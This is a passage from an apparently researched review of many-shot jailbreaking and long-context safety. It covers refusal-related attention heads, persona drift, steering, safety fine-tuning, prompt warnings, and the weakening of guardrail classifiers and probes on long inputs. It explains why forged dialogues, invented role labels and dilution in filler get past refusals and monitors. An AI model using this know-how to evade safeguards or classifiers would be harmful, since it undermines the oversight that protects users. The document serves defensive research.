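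Zhao and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the response back to the prompt, and divided the attention on the harmful request by the attention on the puzzle. The ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, most clearly in layers 15 to 35. If the added text had simply taken the same proportion of attention from everything else, the ratio would have stayed the same. Attention must also have shifted from the harmful words toward the puzzle, which again points to competing content as well as length. (Guardrail classifiers show a related effect, since *LongGuard* found that repeating the unsafe text reversed the loss of attention to it.)

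The researchers then picked the 60 heads whose attention to the harmful request fell most consistently as the context grew. Disabling six of them weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads. Heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

This is causal evidence that these heads support the refusal signal. It doesn't show that lost attention causes compliance, because the researchers measured the strength of the signal, not the refusal rate, and disabled the heads instead of restoring their attention to the request.

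*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small group of attention heads in reasoning models that lower the refusal signal on harmful requests. A growing context could therefore weaken refusals either by drawing the attention of heads that support refusal away from the harmful words or by strengthening the heads that suppress refusal. A fall in R alone would not show which had happened.

Experiments that disable attention heads also help test whether safety degrades because models lose ability in general. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that Llama 3 wrote high-quality harmful answers after 50 heads were disabled. In a Qwen model, by contrast, the share of confused or ambiguous replies rose from zero with 50 heads disabled to 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. If a long context interfered with the same heads, Llama might become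 dangerous while Qwen might only become unhelpful.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

Post-training teaches a model to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. A context that draws the model into another character might weaken refusals without affecting its ability to recognize harm.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as lawyer, jester and ghost. They subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the default assistant. A model's position along the resulting direction indicates how close it is to its trained persona.

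They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. The model's persona therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, although the conversation also shaped that message. Context length was not the main cause of the drift.

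Drift predicted harmful behavior moderately well. The researchers gave models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

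Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether a persona can make refusals fail. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the activations at layer 20 while the model responded to 313 harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change to the activations | Refused | Complied | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
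| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at an early layer | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at two late layers | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| Same, with the persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Same, with the persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
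| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

Adding the persona almost eliminated refusals, but more than half of the answers became incoherent. Zhong and Li emphasize the recovery to 96.8% when they removed the persona at layer 20, the same layer where they had added it, so the removal mostly undid their own change. The recovery to 85.9% at layer 22 is more informative, because the persona had already affected two further layers.

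They conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but that the persona keeps it from producing a refusal. The early-layer result supports this, since adding the refusal direction before the persona did not bring refusals back. But the "complied" label in that row is doubtful because another judge gave the answers a harmfulness score of only 0.8%.

Many-shot prompts portray an assistant that complies with everything, similar to the persona Zhong and Li added. Such prompts may therefore stop a model from refusing without stopping it from recognizing harm. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives some support for this, since harm-related features stayed active in the middle layers even when an attack got past a model's refusals. But Zhong and Li used single short requests, so their experiment doesn't show that a long series of planted dialogues has the same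 effect.

The signal may also persist at token positions that a measurement doesn't cover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harm became clearer as a harmful answer went on, but only when the activations were read at an inserted copy of the marker that opens an assistant's turn. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) likewise found that reading the signal only at the last token does not reliably detect jailbreaks. The decline that Zhao and colleagues measured at the last token may therefore overstate how much of the signal the model has lost.

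### How examples change the model's state

Long contexts can change what a direction in a model's activations represents, as well as where the activations lie along it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found directions in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After they replayed a conversation in which an assistant makes spiritual claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god, false answers to questions about chakras scored as more "factual" than true ones along the same directions. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

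Gemma adapted to the assistant text in the conversation even though a different model had written it. Forged dialogues exploit the same weakness. Openly fictional science fiction stories changed the activations much less, even though they also filled the context. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker change and the 4-billion version almost none, which is consistent with the suggestion that larger models are more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking.

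*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a parallel in behavior. It presented the same harmful answers either as examples of the model's own conduct or as evidence about someone else. The answers were much more likely to cause harmful behavior on unrelated questions when the model had to continue the pattern, a difference that length and harmful text alone would not explain.

Bigelow and colleagues extend the S-curve that they fitted to personality questions so that it also covers steering. Examples still add evidence for a character, while steering changes the model's prior belief in it:

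ln(odds) = b + a m + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m the strength of the steering. The constant b is the starting log-odds, a and γ set the effects of steering and examples, and α discounts later examples. The model switches character when the odds are even, at

N* = [−(a m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch comes after 36 examples. Steering against the character with a m = −2 delays it to 64, and a m = −6 delays it to 144. Constant steering, like training that only lowers the prior, delays the switch but cannot prevent it.

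On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions of how many examples it takes to switch the model's behavior had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured numbers. The experiments varied both steering and the number of examples directly, so they show that each causes behavior to change. The idea that both change one underlying belief remains an interpretation. The formula held only for moderate steering, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The tests used yes-or-no questions about personality and similar tasks, so they don't show whether the formula works for detailed answers to harmful requests.

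*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested harmful requests in many-shot attacks with up to 256 examples, before and after removing weights tied to harmful output. In two Qwen models, harmfulness rose with the number of examples before the removal but stayed essentially flat after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmfulness rose sharply between 8 and 32 examples and then leveled off. Removing the weights in that model reduced harmfulness most when there were few or many examples.

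This is causal evidence that examples work partly through a specific set of weights, not only by making the prompt longer. But the pruned models also produced garbled and off-topic text, so lost ability may account for some of the improvement. According to the paper, a weakened model may also repeat harmful text from the examples, which a judge such as Llama Guard 3 could mistake for a new harmful answer.

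### Restoring refusals by editing activations

If a weak refusal signal causes compliance, strengthening the signal should restore refusals. Adding the refusal direction does make models refuse, but they also refuse many harmless requests. In Zhao and colleagues' test on Qwen3-14B, adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that steering along any of the refusal directions it tested gave nearly the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

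Steering may not work at all against a strong attack. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that supplies the beginning of the model's answer, and found that adding a refusal direction restored no refusals at any strength. No single direction predicted refusal well either. The best scored 0.727, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Stabilizing the persona has worked better. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when a model has drifted too far from the assistant:

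h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant direction and τ is the lowest position allowed. If h · v falls below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise, the activations stay the same. Unlike steering with a constant strength, the correction grows with the drift, so more examples could not push the model below τ along this direction, though they could still affect it in other ways.

Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new prompts. The jailbreaks assigned the model a role rather than filling the context with hundreds of examples.

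A steering correction that developers tune on short prompts could do nothing in a long context, or even make the model's behavior worse. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction that made it more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when the context was empty. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no". Steering had the same effect before and after the conversation about consciousness.

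## Can safety training flatten the curve or only shift it?

Steering is still experimental, and companies depend mainly on post-training to make their models refuse. If post-training only raises C in the power law, an attacker can still succeed by writing a longer prompt. To stop many-shot jailbreaking, it must also lower α or raise K.

### What a fix has to change

In the invented example, C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, so the attack needs 64 examples to lower the NLL to the danger level of 1. The table shows how three kinds of improvement change that number. The last column assumes the attacker also uses a second jailbreak that halves C.

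| Effect of training | Examples needed | Examples needed with a second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 16 |
| C doubles to 16 | 256 | 64 |
| α halves to 0.25 | 4,096 | 256 |
| K rises to 1.2 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Doubling C greatly improves the result of a short test, cutting the chance of the harmful answer after one example from about one in 3,000 to one in 9 million. But the attacker can offset this with four times as many examples, or with the second jailbreak and the original 64. C would have to be about 55 to withstand the 3,000 or so examples that fit in a million-token window. A C that high puts the chance after one example below one in 10²³. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.26 would give the same protection against those 3,000 examples.

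Of these changes, only raising K works at every length, but a small increase isn't enough. With K at 1.2, the probability of the harmful answer can still approach 30%. Keeping the probability of a one-word harmful answer below one in 10,000 would take a K of at least 9.2.

Researchers can't tell from refusal rates on short prompts whether training flattened the curve or only shifted it, so they compare the curve's slope before and after training. In Bayesian terms, a higher intercept (C) resembles a lower prior, and a shallower slope (lower α) resembles weaker evidence from each example.

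### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several stages of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the NLL of insults and deceptive answers rose, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt held few examples. The exponent did not fall, and further examples kept making harmful answers more likely. (In one figure caption, the researchers write that training decreases the intercept. Their main text describes an increase, which is the direction that fits a less likely harmful answer.)

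Reinforcement learning can also raise the NLL without making a model safer, because it can make the model more confident in its preferred answers, which leaves less probability for everything else. To check whether this explained the rise, the researchers recomputed the NLL of insults at several settings of temperature, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the NLL only slightly compared with the rise during reinforcement learning, so most of the rise had another cause.

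### Training against the attack itself

Anil and colleagues then trained models on the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote prompts with one to ten examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final request could each be harmless or harmful, which gave eight combinations, and the final answer was always harmless. They tested the model on prompts with up to 30 examples.

Over about a billion tokens of training, harmful answers became less likely at the start of the curve, but the exponent stayed largely the same. When the examples in the prompt showed good behavior, the exponent went to zero, because the model had learned to give harmless answers without any examples. It still learned harmful behavior from harmful examples.

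The reinforcement learning experiment used a smaller version of Claude 2.0. The researchers replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. The model initially gave harmful answers to some of these attacks, and the preference model penalized those answers. The intercept again rose and the exponent stayed the same. Changing the share of attack prompts in the training mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference. K did not change significantly during either kind of training.

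"Many-shot Jailbreaking" concludes that none of these methods gives lasting protection, though it doesn't rule out that a qualitatively different kind of training could. It also warns that if many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, removing the weakness could damage a useful ability.

However, their measurements would probably miss a modest flattening. The NLL covers long written answers and stayed between roughly 250 and 330 in the targeted training plots. If K is zero, an exponent of only about 0.08 would produce a fall from 330 to 250 between 1 and 30 examples. Changes to a slope that small are hard to see on a graph.

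*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why training might only shift the curve. As harmful examples accumulated, the model's activations on a fixed harmful request moved across the boundary that safety training had taught it between harmful and harmless requests. The paper offers a proof that processing harmful examples in a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on harmful data. If so, safety training sets the starting point and each harmful example undoes some of that training. But training could still flatten the curve if it reduced the effect of each example.

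### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery got a flatter curve on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by combining fine-tuning with input sanitization. In sanitization, the company hosting the model removes the real role markers from user input, so an attacker has to make up substitutes.

The fine-tuning made a single pass over about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks containing either 8 to 49 examples of the assistant answering harmful questions or 8 to 65 examples of it insulting the user, and each ended with an appropriate reply. Half of the attacks used the real role markers, and the other half put the whole dialogue inside one user message with randomly chosen labels. The remaining data were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational style and in-context learning.

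The researchers tested the result on four sets of attacks. "Harmful 1" and "Insults" came from the same sources as the training attacks but used different examples, while "Harmful 2" and "Harmful 3" came from other sources. The slopes in the next table appear to be the change in the logarithm of the per-token NLL each time the number of examples doubles, because that reading reproduces the paper's other figures. A negative slope means more examples help the attacker.

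| Test set | Not fine-tuned, invented labels | Fine-tuned, real markers | Fine-tuned, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

On three of the sets, fine-tuning brought the slope to zero or slightly above, so additional harmful examples no longer helped the attacker. On Harmful 1, fine-tuning only halved the slope, even though the model had trained on attacks from the same source.

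The answers also improved. Two commercial models judged answers to 100 attacks from each set, with 28 examples per prompt for Harmful 3 and 48 for the others. The table gives the share of answers that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found appropriate.

| Test set | Not fine-tuned, real markers | Not fine-tuned, invented labels | Fine-tuned, real markers | Fine-tuned, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
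| Harmful 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Removing the role markers alone stopped the harmful answers, but not the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this protection comes partly from the small model not understanding unfamiliar labels, in which case it would protect larger models less. Anil and colleagues' results on Claude 2.0 support this, since unusual labels seemed to help the attacker. The defense also needs a host to filter the input, so it does nothing when people run an open model on their own computers, whereas fine-tuning works in both situations.

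The researchers also tried a stronger version of the training. The main version trained the model only on the final, appropriate reply. The stronger version also trained it to predict the later forged answers, because the researchers thought this would teach it to separate forged assistant text from its own. The slopes flattened considerably, and the model did well in tests of sampled answers. But the training might also have taught the model to produce harmful answers, and the researchers judged it too dangerous to take further.

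### Side effects

A model that refused everything in a long context would also have a flat curve, so Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the fine-tuned model had lost abilities. It refused significantly less often than the original on 200 harmless requests that look alarming. On 200 requests that a model should refuse, it refused slightly more often, though this difference could be due to chance.

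The test of in-context learning was to turn ones and zeros into "evens" and "odds", with up to 64 examples. The two models performed almost identically. This is some evidence that a fix need not damage in-context learning, although the training data included number puzzles in a similar format. A task less like the training data, such as translation into a language the model barely knows, would be a more convincing test.

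On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn, open-ended questions with answers scored by GPT-4, the fine-tuned model averaged 7.73 and the original 7.85, a difference well within chance variation. But when judges directly compared the two models' answers to an ordinary question late in a long conversation, they preferred the original model's answer more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model used fewer lists and explained less. Its refusals were more specific to the request, and the judges tended to prefer them.

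### Why the results conflict

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their flatter slope to the invented labels in the training data. They write that without these labels, the fine-tuned model does not generalize beyond its training set. This may be because a model that sees many different labels has to learn a more general rule, such as that a dialogue inside a user's message is not a record of its own answers. Anil and colleagues' training prompts may have let their models learn something narrower.

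The two studies also differ in the prompt lengths they used for training and testing. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so part of their test went beyond the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples and tested on at most 48, so they measured their flat slopes only within the training range. This doesn't fully explain the different results, because Anil and colleagues' exponent stayed largely the same across the whole range they tested, including the lengths in the training data.

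Model size could matter too. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have steeper slopes. Training on a few thousand conversations might flatten the curve of a weak in-context learner but barely affect a strong one.

Fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales also adds uncertainty, because it assumes that K, the floor, is zero. Over a short range, a curve with a small exponent and no floor can look almost the same as one with a larger exponent and a floor. The next table compares two invented curves of this kind, 2n^(−0.1) and 0.9n^(−0.32) + 1.1.

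| Examples | NLL with no floor | NLL with a floor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| 48 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 1.17 |

Up to 48 examples, the two curves differ by at most about 0.06, which noise could easily hide. Yet only the curve without a floor ever reaches the danger level, at 1,024 examples. Ackerman and Panickssery's data can't show which curve their fine-tuning produced.

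The projection that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 examples is also very uncertain. It applies to Harmful 1 and assumes that failures begin at a per-token NLL of about 1.0. With the published intercept and the slope for real markers, the line reaches that level at roughly 550 examples. Within the slope's reported margin of error, the number could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,200.

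The NLL at which failures begin is also uncertain. Without fine-tuning, the NLL was slightly below 1.0 at 48 examples with invented labels, and the model still answered appropriately 99% of the time. If failures begin only at that lower level, the same line reaches it at about 24,000 examples, or roughly 3 million tokens, which is three times the usual window of the strongest current models. Small differences in the assumptions therefore determine whether the fine-tuning only delays failures or, in practice, prevents them.

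Ackerman and Panickssery used a context window too short to test this projection, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model on 128,000 tokens, so researchers could use existing tools to test the fine-tuned version at 256 examples.

### Meta's claim about Llama 3

Meta has also trained against the attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report, describes supervised fine-tuning on examples in which a prompt containing demonstrations of unsafe behavior is followed by a safe answer. Meta reports that this neutralized long-context attacks "even for 256-shot attacks", with little or no effect on wrongful refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

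The published evidence is thin. Meta reports results only for its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. It compares that model with unnamed competitors and gives no slope or intercept. The many-shot test ends with a request unrelated to the earlier dialogue. Anil and colleagues found that this usually made the attack harder than ending with a request on the same topic. The test also has no harmless counterpart, so Meta did not measure wrongful refusals on it.

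Independent tests of the smaller Llama 3.1 models give mixed results. Ackerman and Panickssery started from the version that Meta released, which had presumably already had this training. With 48 examples, it still gave inappropriate answers to 44% of the Harmful 1 attacks and insulted the user in nearly all of the Insults attacks. On the same 8B model, Ma and colleagues' plain many-shot attack succeeded on up to 45% of AdvBench requests, while Kim and colleagues' attack with 512 harmful examples succeeded on none of theirs.

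In Kim and colleagues' tests, the 70B model's compliance jumped from 4% with 256 harmful examples to 78% with 512. This fits Meta's claim, at exactly the length Meta mentions. Training may have protected the model only up to a certain length. But 512 examples also filled the context window, so the jump doesn't prove this.

None of these tests refutes the claim about the 405B model. Meta found that its 8B models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B models to become comparably safe, so the smallest model may be the hardest to protect. Insults may be a separate problem, because Meta describes its test dialogues as unsafe requests with unsafe answers, which doesn't cover a rude reply to a harmless question.

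Kim and colleagues suspect that training against harmful examples also makes a model more vulnerable after harmless ones. If so, a developer who tested only the attacks used in training would miss this vulnerability.

### Training on long contexts since then

Safety training still seems to rely mostly on short prompts. *When Refusals Fail* suggests this as one possible reason why AI agents refuse erratically in long contexts, because a long task would be unlike anything in the training data. It also warns that a safety measure developed for one model on long tasks may not work for another, since the models behaved so differently.

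Training on longer prompts is the obvious remedy, and it is feasible. A prompt with 250 examples as long as those used against Claude 2.0 takes about 85,000 tokens. A training set of 4,000 such prompts would come to about 340 million tokens, roughly a third of what Anil and colleagues processed in their targeted supervised fine-tuning. It is still unclear whether the benefit extends to prompts longer than any in the training set.

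### What would settle the question

The decisive experiment would measure slopes far beyond the training length on a model about as large as those companies now sell. Researchers could train three copies of the same model on attacks of up to 10, 50 and 250 examples, with both real and invented labels. They would then test these copies and a fourth without this training on up to about 3,000 examples, which nearly fills a million-token window.

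If each copy starts to fail soon after its training limit, the training has taught resistance only at familiar lengths. If all the curves fall equally steeply from different heights, the training has raised C, as Anil and colleagues found. If the copy trained on 50 examples stays flat at 3,000, the fine-tuning result on Llama 3.1 8B holds at scale. A range that wide would also let researchers estimate α and K separately instead of assuming that K is zero.

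The test attacks should include a kind of bad behavior that was absent from the training data, and some should add a second jailbreak, since an attacker can use one to lower C again. The researchers would also need to sample answers as well as compute NLLs. They would need to test the same models on harmless tasks with hundreds of examples, because a flat curve could otherwise mean that the model had stopped learning from its prompt.

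## Warnings, filters and separate classifiers as defenses

If training only delays the attack, a company can add defenses that don't change the model's weights. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) groups these by where they act. Input modification changes the user's prompt before the model reads it, an input guard blocks harmful prompts, and an output guard judges the prompt and the answer together. Removing forged role markers, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, is a form of input modification. Any of these defenses can also hinder legitimate users, especially those who send long documents or many examples.

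### Warnings and refusal examples

Anil and colleagues tested two prompt-based defenses on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks with 8 to 205 examples. The first put 20 other harmful questions before the attack, each followed by a refusal that Claude 2.0 had written. The second put a warning before the attack that the upcoming question might be a trick, and a short reminder after the attack to answer only if doing so didn't conflict with the model's principles.

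| Defense | Attack success rate with 205 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Refusal examples first | 54% |
| Warnings before and after | 2% |

The paper's main text gives these as results for the deception category, but its appendix describes questions from all four categories. The 61% fits the appendix better, because the undefended attack had earlier succeeded on 73% of deception requests and on an average of 59% across all four.

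The Bayesian account predicts a small effect from the refusal examples, because 205 examples of compliance outnumber 20 refusals by about ten to one. More refusals might help, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to resize a defense to match each attack.

The warnings worked far better at every attack length tested. This may be because the reminder stays next to the request however long the attack is, whereas Lowet and Kurzeja's safety instruction lost its benefit with distance. Repeating the instruction at the end would add only a few dozen tokens. But Anil and colleagues always used both warnings together, so it is unclear from their results which one mattered.

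The researchers also used attacks not adapted to the warnings, and they tested only Claude 2.0, a 2023 model. They did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful, leaving that to future work. The warning told the model that the question might be harmless, but they report no refusal rates on harmless requests.

A developer could instead limit prompt length, though Anil and colleagues call this undesirable because it makes the model less useful. An 8,000-token limit would allow about 23 examples of the length they used, and Claude 2.0 complied with at most 18% of malicious requests after 32 examples. But Zheng and colleagues' strengthened examples would fit within that limit, so it would block long documents without stopping a skilled attacker.

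### Guardrail classifiers on long texts

A guardrail classifier labels text instead of answering requests, so examples of compliance don't necessarily affect it as they would a chatbot. But most guardrails are language models that read the same long text. *LongGuard*, from August 2026, tested 15 guardrails, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. It inserted short passages already labeled safe or unsafe into Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words (up to about 44,000 tokens).

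The table shows the share of unsafe and safe texts that the guardrails labeled correctly, known as recall.

| Guardrail | Unsafe, 256 words | Unsafe, 32,768 words | Safe, 256 words | Safe, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 69% | 81% | 80% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 88% | 33% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 15% | 92% | 98% |
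| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 0% | 84% | 57% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 23% | 87% | 88% |

Recall of unsafe text fell by 50 points on average, while recall of safe text barely changed. (The paper's text gives a fall of 1.3 points for safe text, but the figures in its table average to a rise of 1.3.) Most guardrails became more likely to label any text safe. ShieldGemma labeled all of the longest texts safe, so it scored perfectly on the safe ones and caught none of the unsafe ones. A company that monitored only false alarms would not notice this failure.

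WildGuard failed differently. At the greatest length, 40% of its outputs did not follow the required format, and the researchers counted these as wrong.

At about 16,000 words, the guardrails' recall of harmful passages was also 31 points lower when the passage was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at the beginning or end. Recall declined with other filler too. On six of the guardrails, recall of unsafe text fell by 41 points in conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese text.

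### Dilution and length

Harmless filler both lengthens the input and dilutes the harmful passage. *LongGuard* separates the two effects with a second set of texts, which repeat each harmful passage until it fills the whole length. These texts contain no harmless filler, so dilution can't explain any loss in performance on them.

Excluding the loose settings, average recall fell from 85% to 68% with the repeated passages and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Length would therefore account for about a third of the loss with filler, and dilution for the rest. The true effect of length could be larger, because a guardrail that misses one copy of a passage may still flag another.

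The researchers then measured attention in six guardrails from the last input token, where the model produces its verdict. As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, this token's attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while its attention to the filler rose. The model's margin for "unsafe" over "safe" also shrank.

To test for causation, they hid parts of the longer texts from the guardrails. Average recall rose from 48% to 70% when only the harmful passage was visible and fell to 24% when only an equal amount of filler was visible. In the filler-only test, the guardrails were labeling harmless Wikipedia text unsafe, so harmless text may also have triggered some of their correct verdicts on the full texts.

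The top 5% of attention heads carried between 28% and 52% of the attention to the harmful passage. Multiplying that attention by eight in the selected heads raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same in random heads slightly lowered it. These heads help the guardrail detect harm, but strengthening them recovered much less recall than removing the filler did.

Length can matter more for other designs. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests kNNGuard, a classifier that needs no training. kNNGuard compares a model's activations on a new prompt with those on 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, and labels the prompt according to the closest ones. The paper measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. On two small models, the rate for activation-based scores averaged 0.742 for prompts of up to 256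 tokens and 0.554 for prompts above 1,000.

The harmful subject ran through the whole text of these long prompts, so dilution is probably not the main cause. But the comparison examples were all short, and a model's activations shift as its input gets longer. Using longer comparison examples raised the score to 0.722, and scoring the prompt in 256-token windows raised it further, to 0.828. Part of the problem was therefore a mismatch in length between the classifier's comparison examples and the prompts it scored.

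### Checking a text in chunks

*LongGuard* proposes two remedies that need no retraining. Chunked detection splits a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately and labels the whole text unsafe if any piece is unsafe. Head sharpening makes the attention heads that find harmful passages concentrate more strongly on the tokens they already favor. Both remedies run only if the guardrail finds nothing unsafe in the full text, and their settings depend on the text's length.

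The table gives averages for six guardrails. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct.

| Measure | No remedy | Chunked detection | Head sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for unsafe text | 65 | 82 | 76 |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Many-shot attacks detected | 74% | 100% | 80% |
| Harmful requests in related filler detected | 65% | 81% | 75% |
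| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one check | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Without a remedy, detection of many-shot attacks fell from 93% at about 4,000 words to 39% at about 64,000. YuFeng-XGuard, one of the six, detected only 11% of them and gave an invalid output 88% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the examples in the prompt hijacking the guardrail. In-context learning can therefore affect a separate classifier as well as the model it protects. After chunking, YuFeng-XGuard detected every attack, probably because each chunk held too few examples to set a pattern.

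The price of chunking is false alarms, because each added piece gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of pieces. Suppose p is one in a thousand. The chance is 6% with 64 pieces and 40% with 512. A million-token context contains about 1,465 pieces of 512 words, which raises it to 77%.

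*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the same bias in classifiers for emotional content. The classifiers flagged a conversation if any message triggered them, so longer conversations were more likely to cause false alarms.

*LongGuard* reports that 35% of safe 32,768-word texts were wrongly flagged when divided into 512-word pieces, and 75% when divided into 64-word pieces. Many of the safe passages came from benchmarks designed to look alarming, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer errors. But the researchers had removed all filler that any of a set of guardrails classified as unsafe. Real documents aren't screened this way, which might lead to more errors.

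Head sharpening caused fewer false alarms but requires access to the guardrail's internals. Neither remedy helped much with guardrails that already handled long texts well. PolyGuard's average score across five tests fell by 0.1 points with chunking, and Qwen3Guard's rose by less than 2 points.

### Probes at a million tokens

Google DeepMind has tested classifiers on much longer inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations the main model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code to nearly a million tokens.

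| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe weighting tokens by attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Same, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Same, using only the highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
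| Probe using the highest 10-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores fails because the many harmless tokens dilute the few harmful ones. Suppose that 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and the other 899,950 tokens score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score finds the harmful tokens, but a single stray high score among 900,000 harmless tokens causes a false alarm. Looking for a short run of high scores avoids most of both problems. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

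Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts by following written instructions, missed no more long attacks than short ones. A capable enough classifier can therefore handle almost a million tokens, though the weaker Flash Lite could not. Running Flash on every request would be expensive. Using a probe first and sending only the uncertain 8% of requests to Flash gave a slightly lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars are wide.

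The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Each long attack hid a single request among code, so these attacks tested dilution, not many-shot prompting. The probe with the 10-token average also missed 42% of short attacks after another model rewrote them as stories.

### Judging the whole conversation

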